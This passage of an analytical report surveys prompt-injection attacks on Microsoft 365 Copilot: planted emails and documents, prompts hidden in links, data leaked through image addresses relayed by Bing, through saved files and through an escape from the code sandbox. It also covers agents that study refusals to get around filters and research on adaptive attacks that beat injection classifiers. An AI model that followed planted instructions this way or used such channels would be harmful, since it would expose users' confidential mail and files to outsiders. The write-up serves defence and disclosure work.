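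Microsoft could also have closed this entry point by making Copilot Search treat text from a link only as search terms, or wait for a keypress before giving it to the model, as the consumer Copilot appears to have done after Reprompt. As in Reprompt, a better model wouldn't have been enough, because the prompt appeared to come from the user.

Closing the entry point alone would have been a poor fix, because Copilot also reads emails from outsiders. An email with similar instructions might have exploited the late sanitiser and the Bing relay without the user clicking a link. Varonis didn't report testing this, but EchoLeak had shown that an email could make Copilot write an image address. Fixing both the sanitiser and the relay would have protected against leaks through this channel, whether the instructions came from a link or an email.

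### How serious Microsoft considered it

Microsoft's advisory for CVE-2026-42824, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical on the company's own scale but only 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale. The attack was simple and the attacker needed no account, but the victim had to click. Microsoft recorded a high impact on confidentiality and none on the integrity or availability of data.

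News reports disagreed about the score. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported that the US National Vulnerability Database had given 7.5, and Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explained that the database had scored the flaw as needing no user interaction. That alone accounts for the difference under the CVSS formula. But The Next Web found 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the database's, so the database may have corrected its entry. The lower score is more accurate because the attack needed a click. TechRadar reported a rating of 10 out of 10, which doesn't match Microsoft's record.

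The click explains only part of the gap between SearchLeak's severity score of 6.5 and EchoLeak's 9.3. Microsoft judged that EchoLeak's damage could extend beyond the flawed component but made no such judgement about SearchLeak, although both attacks used Copilot to take data from elsewhere in Microsoft 365. If it had, SearchLeak would have scored 7.4. The scores are therefore only a rough guide to how the two attacks compare, and they aren't a good measure of how much a particular company stood to lose.

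### The dates and the undisclosed fix

Neither Varonis's post nor Microsoft's advisory gives the date the researchers reported the flaw. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of the public catalogue entry, shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 April 2026 and published the entry on 4 June. A company can reserve numbers in batches before it needs them, so the April date doesn't establish when Microsoft learned of the flaw. People outside the two companies therefore can't calculate how long the fix took, although they can for Reprompt, which took 135 days.

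Microsoft said in its advisory that it had "already" fully mitigated the vulnerability and that customers didn't need to do anything. It also recorded no exploitation. Underhill recommends that organisations verify that Copilot is fully patched, but this is hard to do because the fix was server-side, so they have no update to install and no version number to check.

Customers had a somewhat better chance of spotting this attack than of spotting Reprompt, because the request to Bing came from the user's own browser. The Next Web suggests monitoring for unusual requests to Bing's image search. However, a company that doesn't decrypt its employees' web traffic would see only a connection to Bing, which is common in an office.

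The advisory doesn't describe what Microsoft changed. It classifies the flaw as command injection, which means that software failed to neutralise special characters in untrusted text before using it in a command. This might refer to the prompt in the link or to the HTML in the answer. The advisory doesn't mention Bing or the timing of the sanitiser. The category also suggests a simpler remedy than Microsoft had for the prompt, because neutralising special characters doesn't stop ordinary words from instructing a language model.

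EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak were disclosed over a year, not six months as The Next Web says. The Next Web also goes too far in saying that each bypassed protections the previous fix should have established. The Reprompt fix was for the consumer Copilot, and there's no public evidence that Microsoft had applied it to Copilot Search and that Varonis then got around it. More likely, Microsoft didn't apply the lesson from Reprompt to Copilot Search in time, although even that is uncertain because the report date is missing.

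One of the ReLeak attacks also sent data through Bing in an image address, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* says the researchers reported the attacks to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft had already announced the SearchLeak fix by then, so the fix probably hadn't removed Bing from the allowlist altogether. Microsoft may have moved the sanitiser, stopped links from running prompts, or blocked the image-search address while leaving another way through Bing open.

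## ReLeak in 2026: three new ways out

On 3 December 2026, less than six months after Varonis published SearchLeak, the team that discovered EchoLeak published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it called ReLeak. The team was known as Aim Labs in 2025 and is now Cato AI Labs, part of the security company Cato Networks. Like EchoLeak, all three attacks began with an email that the user never had to open, but they differed in how they sent the data out. One used an image and Bing, another used a file that Copilot saved, and the third used a program that Copilot ran in an environment supposedly cut off from the network.

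### The email still worked

The outsider's email could sit unread in the inbox until the user asked Copilot an ordinary work question. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering, it followed the email's instructions. The Russian security news site SecurityLab.ru (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that the user didn't have to click anything or approve extra permissions, and that Copilot used the user's own access to reach private data. SecurityLab.ru gives no figure for how often a user's question led Copilot to retrieve the email.

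Microsoft had known about this kind of email since January 2025. According to SecurityLab.ru, the company changed its protections after EchoLeak, but Copilot could still treat instructions from an untrusted source as part of the user's task.

The details come from Cato, which sells security products, and AIAIAI.FYI labels the story credible but not independently confirmed. But there is little reason to doubt that the flaws existed, since each attack has its own number in the public CVE catalogue and Microsoft fixed all three. Finer details, such as how long the data took to arrive, depend on Cato's own tests.

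### An image through Bing, again

The first attack, CVE-2026-124115, reused an old channel. Copilot put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The user's browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's servers passed the data on to the outsider through Bing.

SecurityLab.ru notes that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed at least one click to open the link containing the prompt. The new attack therefore roughly combined EchoLeak's method of delivering the prompt with SearchLeak's method of sending data out.

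The two attacks may not have used the same part of Bing. SearchLeak used the "Search by Image" feature, as SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* also reports. For Cato's attack, SecurityLab.ru refers only to Bing's search infrastructure, and Nexo Causal calls Bing an intermediary without naming a feature. Cato may have used the image search or another Bing service that fetches addresses, so it is safest to call its route a close variant of SearchLeak's. Identifying the service would show whether the SearchLeak fix, which TechRadar dates to June, left the first relay open or closed it but left another open.

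The image also had to appear in Copilot's answer, which Microsoft's output filter was meant to prevent. The filter had failed to catch one notation in EchoLeak and had run too late in SearchLeak. SecurityLab.ru doesn't explain how Cato got past the filter. Microsoft may have fixed the timing only in Copilot Search, the page that Varonis attacked, and left a similar fault elsewhere in Copilot, but this is a guess.

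### A file that nobody opened

The second attack, CVE-2026-124132, used a channel created by a newer feature, which lets Copilot produce Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in the user's OneDrive or SharePoint. In Cato's tests, the planted instructions made Copilot save a file containing a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's servers then processed the file in the background and contacted that address. The data reached Cato's server between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even though the user hadn't opened the file.

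File-storage services run many automatic processes on new files. These may create a thumbnail, scan for malware or index the text for search, and some can contact an address in the file. SecurityLab.ru doesn't identify which process contacted Cato's server.

As in SearchLeak, the danger came from a model that could look up a secret and write it into an address. The background processing may have been years old, but it became useful for exfiltration once an assistant that reads private mail could also save files.

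The attack resembles the link-preview leaks in Slack, where a server also fetches a link that an assistant has written. A preview usually loads as soon as the message appears, next to text the user can see. Cato's link was inside a document, and the request came later, when the user might already have closed Copilot.

No browser was involved, so the Content Security Policy on Copilot's page couldn't stop this request. A filter that cleans up the on-screen answer may not check a saved spreadsheet. The user's employer couldn't block the request on its own network either, because it went from Microsoft's servers to the outsider's.

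It would also be hard to investigate afterwards. Nexo Causal recommends comparing incoming outside emails with Copilot's searches, the image addresses in its answers and the browser's requests to outside domains. This is a reasonable start, but a search for outside domains would miss the first two ReLeak attacks, because the browser contacted only Bing in the first and made no request in the second. The saved file might be better evidence, since it should still contain the link and the stolen data unless someone deleted or changed it.

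The delay makes this channel less useful for stealing short-lived data. Maria's login code might expire before it reached the outsider, but a contract or a list of salaries would be just as valuable eight minutes later.

### A sandbox that reached the network

The third attack, CVE-2026-78501, broke the promised isolation of Copilot's *code interpreter*, which lets the model write and run programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Outsiders may influence what the model writes, so Microsoft runs these programs in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain any damage they do.

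In its documentation, Microsoft describes the sandbox as a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which the system destroys when the session ends. Microsoft says these machines "don't allow any inbound or outbound traffic" and that this prevents data exfiltration. Cato nevertheless got Copilot to run code that sent private data directly to an outside server.

If it had worked as described, cutting off the machine's network connection would have been a stronger defence than a Content Security Policy, because it would also have blocked relays through trusted domains. The failure was also potentially more serious, because a program can split a long document across many requests, while a single image address can hold only a limited amount of text.

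Customers had reason to believe the documentation. In a July guide, the consultancy Team 400 (2026) says it took several Australian clients through the design during risk assessments. The guide presents the lack of a network connection as one of three sound decisions and stresses that the machine has no network at all. Cato began reporting the ReLeak flaws to Microsoft on 29 July.

By then, other researchers had already escaped from Copilot's sandbox once, although an earlier attempt had failed. IlSoftware.it's *Conquistati i privilegi root in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise* reports that Microsoft added a Python sandbox to the business Copilot in April 2025. Eye Security, a security company, soon gained *root* access, meaning full control of the system inside the sandbox, but it found no confidential data there and all its attempts to break out failed. Microsoft fixed the flaw by July 2025.

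Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of the data security company Rubrik, got further with an attack called ChatMate. A user gave Copilot a document, and hidden instructions in it made Copilot start the code interpreter. The code escaped from the sandbox and opened a two-way connection to the attacker, who could then type prompts into the victim's Copilot, read the answers and use them to choose the next prompt.

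According to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, the demonstration included a request for every document containing a password. The victim saw only a harmless answer about the uploaded file. Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft completed a server-side fix in April and paid a $48,000 bounty.

Ori Lahav, a researcher at Rubrik, explained that the sandbox was designed without internet access but ran on an underlying machine that had it. A flaw in the Azure software that runs such sandboxes let code escape to that machine, where it could send data out. Lahav also said that the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to break in, was larger than the sandbox needed.

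SecurityLab.ru says that Cato broke the sandbox's network isolation but doesn't say how. The separate CVE number suggests a different flaw from Rubrik's, though it could also be a variant that the April fix didn't cover. Either way, Microsoft's promise of no outbound traffic failed twice in 2026. The code interpreter is also available to agents that organisations build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, but SecurityLab.ru says it is unconfirmed that the ReLeak flaws affected those agents.

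Amazon's code interpreter had a similar gap. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes how the security company BeyondTrust sent data out of a mode labelled as having no network access. The sandbox still allowed queries to the *domain name system* (DNS), the internet's directory for finding a server by its name. A query can reach a server run by the name's owner, so a program can leak data by putting it in the name it looks up.

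Amazon decided that the DNS access was intended and advised customers who needed complete isolation to use another mode. Microsoft fixed the flaw that Cato reported. Microsoft's response was better for customers who had relied on the written guarantee, since they had no reason to look for a safer setting.

SecurityLab.ru reports that the third ReLeak flaw's severity score was raised from 7.4 to 8.6 out of 10, but doesn't say why. Under the CVSS formula, the same flaw can score 7.4 if the victim has to take part and 8.6 if not, provided it exposes data beyond the faulty component. Whoever set the first score may have treated the user's question to Copilot as taking part. SecurityLab.ru couldn't confirm public scores for the other two flaws.

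### How long the fixes took

Cato sent its three findings to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft released fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. SecurityLab.ru lists these dates in order of release without matching them to attacks, so the dates give only a range for how long each fix took.

| Date of fix | Days since Cato's last report | Days since Cato's first report |
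|---|---:|---:|
| 17 September | 28 | 50 |
| 11 November | 83 | 105 |
| 15 November | 87 | 109 |

Even the longest possible wait was shorter than the 135 days for Reprompt, the five months this team had waited for the EchoLeak fix, and the roughly eight months for CoSnitch. Microsoft may have become quicker at handling such reports, or may have given these higher priority because the attacks needed no click.

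Cato published 18 days after the last fix and said it knew of no affected customers or real attacks. As with EchoLeak, Microsoft was better placed to check, especially for the second attack, in which its own servers sent the data.

### Using AI agents to find a way out

Cato used AI agents to help search for weaknesses. SecurityLab.ru reports that the agents, directed by Cato's researchers, generated test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted later tests. This automated part of the trial and error that such work normally requires.

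Varonis researchers had used refusals in a similar way to find CoSnitch by questioning Copilot about itself. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* quotes them as saying, "The resistance is part of the technique." They had to read each answer and think of the next question themselves, but an agent can repeat that cycle many times while a researcher does something else.

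Searching for an exfiltration channel is well suited to this because success is easy to recognise. The tester can put a harmless marker in a test mailbox. Software can then check whether the marker reaches an outside server, without judging the quality of Copilot's answer. An attacker could also test ideas on his own Copilot account, so failed attempts wouldn't have to reach the victim, though Microsoft might notice them.

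Criminals already use AI in a similar way against other targets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes an intrusion into a Microsoft cloud account in which an agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface. Without human help, the agent corrected the mistake and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

In another case, intruders at an internet provider set up an internal relay after their direct connections to the outside failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* reports that Microsoft found most of their techniques familiar and concluded, "What changed was the tempo." Microsoft thought an AI tool had probably helped but found no proof that it had worked entirely on its own. Neither case involved Copilot, but these intruders, much like Cato, had to find another way out when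 the first was blocked.

It is harder to tell how much effort the agents saved in finding ReLeak. SecurityLab.ru doesn't report how many tests they ran, how long the work took or how many of their ideas were useless. The team studied Copilot for about three months before it reported EchoLeak and sent all three ReLeak reports within 23 days, but this is weak evidence that the agents saved time. The team already knew the product well by then, and it may have worked for months before sending the reports. It had also found several attacks at once before using the agents. Ravia wrote in 2025 that Aim Labs had reported several chains involving EchoLeak.

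Automated testing should matter most for probabilistic defences such as the classifier, because an agent can keep rewording an instruction until it gets through. Rewording wouldn't help the agent use a channel that Microsoft had completely closed, but it could try other channels. Some, such as the background processing of saved files, may have been safe for a while mainly because few people would think to test them, and automated testing makes that protection less dependable.

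Microsoft could run the same kind of search, with some advantages over outsiders. It has Copilot's source code and can find out which of its services contact addresses supplied to them. It can also test a feature, such as saving files, before release, which outsiders can do only if they are given early access.

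## What the fixes changed and what came back

Between 2023 and late 2026, Microsoft fixed at least twelve data leaks in its two Copilot assistants, counting ReLeak as three. In the table below, "business" means Microsoft 365 Copilot. A range of days means only the month of a report or fix is public, or the exact date is uncertain. SearchLeak's place in the order is a guess, because neither Varonis nor Microsoft says when it was reported.

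| Attack and date of report | Product | Entry point | Channel | Clicks | Days to fix | Known change | Where the fix acted |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Bing Chat images (April 2023) | Consumer | Web page | Image | 0 | 68 at most | CSP limited images to four hosts | Channel |
| Invisible text in links (February 2024) | Business | Email or document | Link | 1 | 95–143 | Copilot stopped showing links | Channel |
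| EchoLeak (January 2025) | Business | Email | Image, through Teams | 0 | 90–150 | Unknown | Probably channel |
| Mermaid diagram (August 2025) | Business | Workbook | Link in a diagram | 1 | 42 at most | Diagrams lost their links | Channel |
| Reprompt (August 2025) | Consumer | Prompt in a link | Copilot's web requests | 1 | 135 | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps entry point |
| HTML preview (October 2025) | Business | Document | Font request | 0 | 140 | Unknown | Unknown |
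| CoSnitch (December 2025) | Consumer | Prompt in a link | Copilot's web requests | 1 | 230–260 | Unknown | Unknown |
| ChatMate (February 2026) | Business | Document | Code sandbox | 0 | 32–88 | Escape from the sandbox repaired | Channel |
| SearchLeak (unknown) | Business | Prompt in a link | Image, through Bing | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ReLeak, image (July–August 2026) | Business | Email | Image, through Bing | 0 | 28–109 | Unknown | Unknown |
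| ReLeak, saved file (July–August 2026) | Business | Email | Link in a file | 0 | 28–109 | Unknown | Unknown |
| ReLeak, sandbox (July–August 2026) | Business | Email | Code sandbox | 0 | 28–109 | Unknown | Unknown |

Outsiders know roughly what Microsoft changed in only four of the twelve cases, and all four changes closed an exfiltration channel. What still worked after the EchoLeak fix suggests that it did the same. The best evidence that Microsoft closed an entry point is that consumer Copilot began requiring a keypress. No fix in the table is known to have made the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but Microsoft could have improved its classifier alongside any of them without outsiders noticing.

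### What the closed channels achieved

The fixes made data theft harder. In 2023, Rehberger only had to get Bing Chat to output an image link to his own server. All three later image attacks in the table had to go through a Microsoft service because the browser blocked direct requests to the attacker's server. The comparison is imperfect because those attacks targeted a different product with a looser policy, but the barrier was similar.

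Another barrier seems to have held throughout. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* describes a safeguard that stops Copilot from sending emails or submitting web forms by itself. Either would be a more convenient way to steal data than an image address, but none of the twelve attacks used them. The headline's claim that the industry's approach fails "over and over" is a fair description of the leaks, but it leaves out the routes that researchers stopped using.

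However, most of the work of developing a longer attack only has to be done once. An attacker who knew what Aim's team had worked out about EchoLeak could have sent the email to any company that used the product.

### How long customers waited

Of the eleven fixes with known dates, Microsoft made six within 109 days. The fixes for Reprompt, the font leak and CoSnitch took at least 135 days, and the other two took somewhere between 90 and 150.

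Microsoft may be fixing flaws in the business product faster. In 2026, it fixed ChatMate and all three ReLeak flaws within 109 days. Mermaid is the only earlier flaw in that product that it certainly fixed so quickly, though the missing date for SearchLeak could change this pattern. Fixes for the consumer product took longer over time, from at most 68 days for Bing Chat to 135 for Reprompt and at least 230 for CoSnitch. With so few cases, one difficult repair could account for much of the difference.

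Microsoft dealt with the Mermaid attack in six weeks, but Rehberger soon reported the font leak in another feature that displays Copilot's output. A slower review of every such feature might have found both problems.

### Four ways the leaks came back

The eleven attacks after Bing Chat depended on four kinds of weakness. EchoLeak and SearchLeak each combined two kinds, so the counts in the table add up to thirteen. The last column is based on a strict test of whether a broader version of an earlier fix would have blocked each attack.

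| Kind of weakness | Attacks | Count | Preventable by a more careful earlier patch |
|---|---|---:|---|
| The same channel in another format | Invisible text in links, EchoLeak, Mermaid, HTML preview | 4 | EchoLeak and Mermaid; perhaps HTML preview |
| A relay through a trusted domain | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak image | 3 | SearchLeak and ReLeak image |
| A channel added by a new feature | ReLeak saved file | 1 | None |
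| A conventional bug in a barrier | Reprompt, CoSnitch, ChatMate, SearchLeak, ReLeak sandbox | 5 | Perhaps CoSnitch and ReLeak sandbox |

By this test, a more careful patch could have prevented four of the thirteen weaknesses and might have prevented three more. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, the code sandbox was a new feature, but both sandbox attacks are in the last row because Microsoft had put up a barrier there that failed.

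Microsoft's 2024 fix would have covered both EchoLeak's overlooked notation and Logue's diagrams if it had applied wherever Copilot's page creates a link. The Bing Chat fix could not have prevented the 2024 attack in the same way, because it restricted images on a different product's page and was never meant to govern links. The font leak is harder to judge. A general tightening of Copilot's policies after EchoLeak would have stopped it, but Microsoft may have had no particular reason to look at fonts.

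The case for a more careful patch is strongest for relays. After EchoLeak, the obvious next step was to check every other domain on the allowlist for them. The list Ravia published showed signs of neglect, with 14 of its 29 entries appearing twice. It also included Bing, the relay in both later attacks. The table doesn't list the Teams relay as preventable, since no earlier Copilot patch had dealt with relays.

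**New features.** No repair to Copilot's chat page would have stopped the saved-file attack, so Microsoft would have had to find the leak before releasing the feature that allowed it. Copilot Cowork, the agent for longer tasks, may be another new feature that opened a leak, although the table covers only the chat assistants. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a malicious skill that read commands from an attacker's server and could send back Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history.

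ChatMate is the clearest example of a leak that involved a conventional bug. According to HeadTopics, it relied on a *path traversal* flaw in the Azure software that runs the sandboxes. Such a flaw lets a program accept a file location without checking that it stays inside the permitted folder. Programmers have known about this type of bug for decades, and a patch for an earlier Copilot leak would not have needed to change that software. Rubrik's Lahav said that a sandbox for AI is in principle the same as older kinds of containment.

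The late sanitiser in SearchLeak and the incomplete check in Reprompt were also ordinary mistakes, and no earlier fix clearly should have caught them. CoSnitch is a less certain case, because a broader Reprompt fix in January 2026 might have disabled it months before its own patch. It is unknown whether the ChatMate and ReLeak flaws were similar enough that the April fix for ChatMate could have stopped the ReLeak sandbox attack.

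### Did the model go on obeying planted text?

The claim that Microsoft left prompt injection in place rests mainly on what researchers could still do after each fix. The best evidence comes from EchoLeak and ReLeak. About 14 months after Microsoft patched EchoLeak, the same team used ReLeak to attack the same product through the same entry point, an email from a stranger.

Planted documents provide similar evidence. After Microsoft stopped the 2024 attack, Logue, Rehberger and Rubrik each separately reported a new one that began with instructions in a document. Their reports span August 2025 to February 2026, so the attacks probably did not all exploit one brief lapse in the filters.

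The three attacks that began with a prompt in a link are much weaker evidence, because the outsider's words reached the model as if the user had typed them. The exception is the memory flaw reported with CoSnitch, where the instruction came from a web page.

Cowork's skills are a poor test for a similar reason. The user adds them, and the agent is supposed to follow them. The malicious skill shows that users need to be careful about what they install, but not that the model treated data as instructions.

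There is even less evidence for Bing Chat, because Rehberger's retest showed only that the leak had stopped. There is also little evidence from the period since Microsoft's last ReLeak fix in November 2026. Injection probably still works, but this is an inference from the fact that it survived the earlier fixes.

This evidence supports only the claim that injection remained possible. Microsoft may still have made it harder. Ravia wrote that his team had "easily bypassed" the classifier in 2025, while in 2026 the team used AI agents to analyse Copilot's refusals. Copilot may have been refusing more often, or the team may only have had better tools and been looking for new channels. Sending the same planted emails before and after a fix and comparing the success rates would show whether injection had become harder, but neither Microsoft nor the researchers appear to have published such a test.

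### Five teams and a growing product

Only two of the twelve attacks date from before 2025, but this doesn't mean that Copilot has become less secure, because the count depends on who chose to study it. Five researchers or teams found all twelve. The team now at Cato found four, Varonis and Rehberger found three each, and Logue and Rubrik found one each. If Cato and Varonis had studied a different company's assistant, the public record for Copilot would contain only five attacks.

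Researchers also had growing reasons to target Copilot. Microsoft paid Logue nothing in 2025 but paid Rubrik $48,000 in 2026. Publicity is another reason, since eight of the twelve attacks came from companies that sell security products. Aim gave its EchoLeak findings to Goldman at *Fortune* before publication. Rubrik presented ChatMate at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026 and held a press briefing in Tokyo in November to coincide with another security conference.

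This encourages researchers to name an attack and claim a first. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) calls ChatMate the first documented case of "remote prompt execution", which he defines as adaptive, two-way control of an assistant after a single trigger. Varonis had published Reprompt seven months earlier, and its chain of instructions from the attacker's server arguably fits that definition. ChatMate gave the attacker more direct control through live prompts, but counting named "firsts" would exaggerate how often something new had happened.

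Other companies' products had the same problem. Willison wrote in 2025 that he had already seen this way of stealing data in a dozen products. Copilot may have more documented leaks than most products partly because so many companies use it and it can read so much of their data.

In the years the table covers, Microsoft also added connected accounts, a code interpreter and file creation to Copilot. Each gave an attacker more data to steal or another possible way to send it out. Lahav makes this point with Willison's lethal trifecta, saying that the three elements that make an assistant useful also create the risk, and that all three are expanding.

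Copilot's growth explains the saved-file attack well and the two sandbox attacks partly. More researchers and larger rewards help explain why people found so many flaws in 2025 and 2026, but not why the flaws existed. Neither explanation accounts for the return of Bing as a relay, because Bing's image search wasn't a new Copilot feature and Microsoft didn't need more outside researchers to find it.

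Researchers publish the attacks that worked and seldom the ones that failed, so the public record omits almost all of the successes of Microsoft's filters. If a filter stopped 990 of 1,000 planted emails, the public would hear about only a few of the ten that got through. We therefore can't estimate how often Copilot's defences work from the number of published leaks. Those leaks do show that a determined team could get past the defences on several occasions, and because Copilot reads confidential mail, a single bypass may be enough to expose it.

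### What share of Copilot's flaws these are

At least seven of the twelve attacks have a CVE number. It isn't known what share they make up of all the flaws Microsoft catalogued as Copilot information leaks in 2025 and 2026, and a simple search of the CVE catalogue would give a misleading answer.

A CVE number doesn't always stand for one flaw. The three ReLeak attacks each have their own number, but TechRadar describes CoSnitch as three vulnerabilities that Microsoft gave a single number. An entry may also name a product other than Copilot. ChatMate's entry, CVE-2026-32193, concerns Azure's software for running sandboxes, so someone searching only for "Copilot" could miss it. Microsoft's descriptions, such as its single sentence on EchoLeak, are also too brief to show whether two flaws used the same channel.

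The catalogue would also omit flaws that Microsoft found and fixed without publishing anything. There were probably some, since Microsoft discovered further related problems while repairing EchoLeak, and Ravia says his team found more vulnerabilities than the three in its main attack. The twelve cases are best treated as a minimum.

### No known victims

No public report describes a criminal using any of these twelve flaws. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of active exploitation of SearchLeak, and AIAIAI.FYI relays a similar statement from Cato about ReLeak. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak. Ravia repeats a much stronger assurance, that no customers were affected.

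Victims might never have known that an attack involved Copilot. If an outsider had stolen Maria's login code this way and used it, her company would probably have investigated a stolen password or a phishing email, since she would have seen nothing on her screen connecting the break-in to Copilot. A company that had kept its records from the months before the fix could check them for some of these attacks. ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for unusual Copilot Search links and abnormal connections to Bing's image services.

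There are also reasons to think that attackers rarely used these flaws. They had to find each one before Microsoft fixed it, and ordinary phishing needed far less research. With most software, criminals can study a published flaw and then attack customers who haven't installed the patch. They can't do that after a server-side fix, which protects every customer at once. Criminals could still learn from the published Copilot attacks how to attack other assistants, or how to look for the next relay in Copilot.

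## Why the injection itself has stayed

Microsoft doesn't claim it can stop prompt injection. In its July 2025 post, it calls indirect injection an inherent risk of language models, which generate text by probability and respond to endlessly varied wording. Its strategy is to make injection less likely with filters and markings that sometimes fail, and to block the known ways to get data out with rules meant to hold every time. This strategy would produce the pattern in the twelve cases, where the known changes closed channels and planted text kept working.

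### Microsoft's stated strategy

Three of the measures in the post act on the injection itself, and Microsoft classes them all as probabilistic. Developers word the *system prompt*, their standing instructions to the model, to make injection harder. Spotlighting marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages, scans for planted instructions before they influence the answer.

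The deterministic measures apply later, when the model may already have obeyed the injected instructions. Microsoft blocks outside images and certain untrusted links, and it requires the user to approve some actions. It prefers deterministic defences because they give "hard guarantees", but it has none for detecting an injection, so it uses them to restrict the channels through which data could leave.

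That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but if any exfiltration channel stays open, only the filters protect the user's data from an outsider's email. In EchoLeak, the classifier had already failed by the time the attack reached an open channel, according to Reddy and Gujral's timeline.

Microsoft has also looked for better filters. Its TaskTracker method examines a model's internal activity for signs of an injection. Logue apparently drew on this research when he designed his Mermaid attack. In a public contest, LLMail-Inject, more than 800 people submitted over 370,000 prompts to test a set of injection defences.

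Microsoft doesn't appear to have replaced this strategy in 2026. In February it wrote that several behaviours reported in Copilot no longer worked and that its protections kept changing as new techniques came to light. In July it added an email filter to Defender for Office 365, its mail security service. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, describes how the filter looks for planted instructions. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the service treats a message containing them as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it before it reaches the mailbox.

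Copilot can't retrieve an email that never arrived, so this filter protects the user even if the model would have followed the injected instructions. But it works only if it recognises the attack, and only customers with the more expensive licences get it. Cato began reporting its ReLeak attacks in late July, after the preview had begun, but these reports are weak evidence about the filter because Cato's test accounts may not have had it.

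### Why no ordinary patch exists

SQL injection shows how an injection flaw itself can be repaired. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the NCSC, recounts its history. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010. After a decade of breaches, programmers adopted better defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites.

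The repair worked because databases have always handled commands and data differently, and parameterised queries make programmers keep the two separate. It doesn't depend on detecting hostile text, so it works equally well against attacks nobody has seen before.

A language model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, so there is no built-in distinction between instructions and data for a patch to enforce. Developers can detect suspicious text, mark the data, or train the model to prioritize genuine instructions. David C says all of these try to add a distinction to a technology that doesn't have one. He is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword the attack.

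Microsoft's post points to a further difficulty, which is that developers put outside text in front of a model because they want it to influence the answer. A website visitor's text should never affect which command a database runs, so a programmer can rule that out completely. But if a colleague emails Maria that prices have changed and she asks Copilot to draft a quotation, Copilot should take the email into account. The developer wants to allow some kinds of influence and block others, but which ones to allow depends on what Maria meant by her request.

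David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them, like the Unix programs in Ravia's comparison. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that a language model stays confusable, so developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack and shouldn't use a model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns buyers about products that claim to stop injection.

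Current models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, but that doesn't prove training could never make a model behave almost as if it had one. People also receive instructions and information in the same language, and most employees wouldn't send a stranger a login code because a letter told them to, though phishing works on some of them. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a fix like the one for SQL injection. Experiments are needed to find out how close training and filters can come.

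### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and the rest to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Most of the developers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. However, they had usually tested their defences against a fixed set of known attacks or weak automated ones, whereas a real attacker will adapt to the defence.

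The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose an attack method to suit each defence. Its programs wrote an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Separately, more than 500 people competed to break defences by hand.

Most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time, including Microsoft's Spotlighting. Fixed attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting as rarely as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time, and human participants found 265 that worked. The team seems to have tested the version that surrounds text with symbols, so the result may not apply to the version that encodes it. Adapting the attacks also raised their success rate from 2% to 96% against a model specially trained to resist injection.

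The team also tested four injection classifiers, none of them Microsoft's. Adapted attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked harmless, so a classifier couldn't have flagged them without also flagging many legitimate texts. Combining several classifiers didn't solve the problem.

These attackers had plenty of computing power, and their automated attacks on classifiers received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. An outsider attacking Copilot would lack both advantages. The experiment therefore shows that a determined attacker can beat such defences, but not how often criminals would do so. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a larger defence.

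### How often injection works on current models

The models themselves have become harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition held by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in simulated tasks such as sorting email or editing code. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and hid it from the user.

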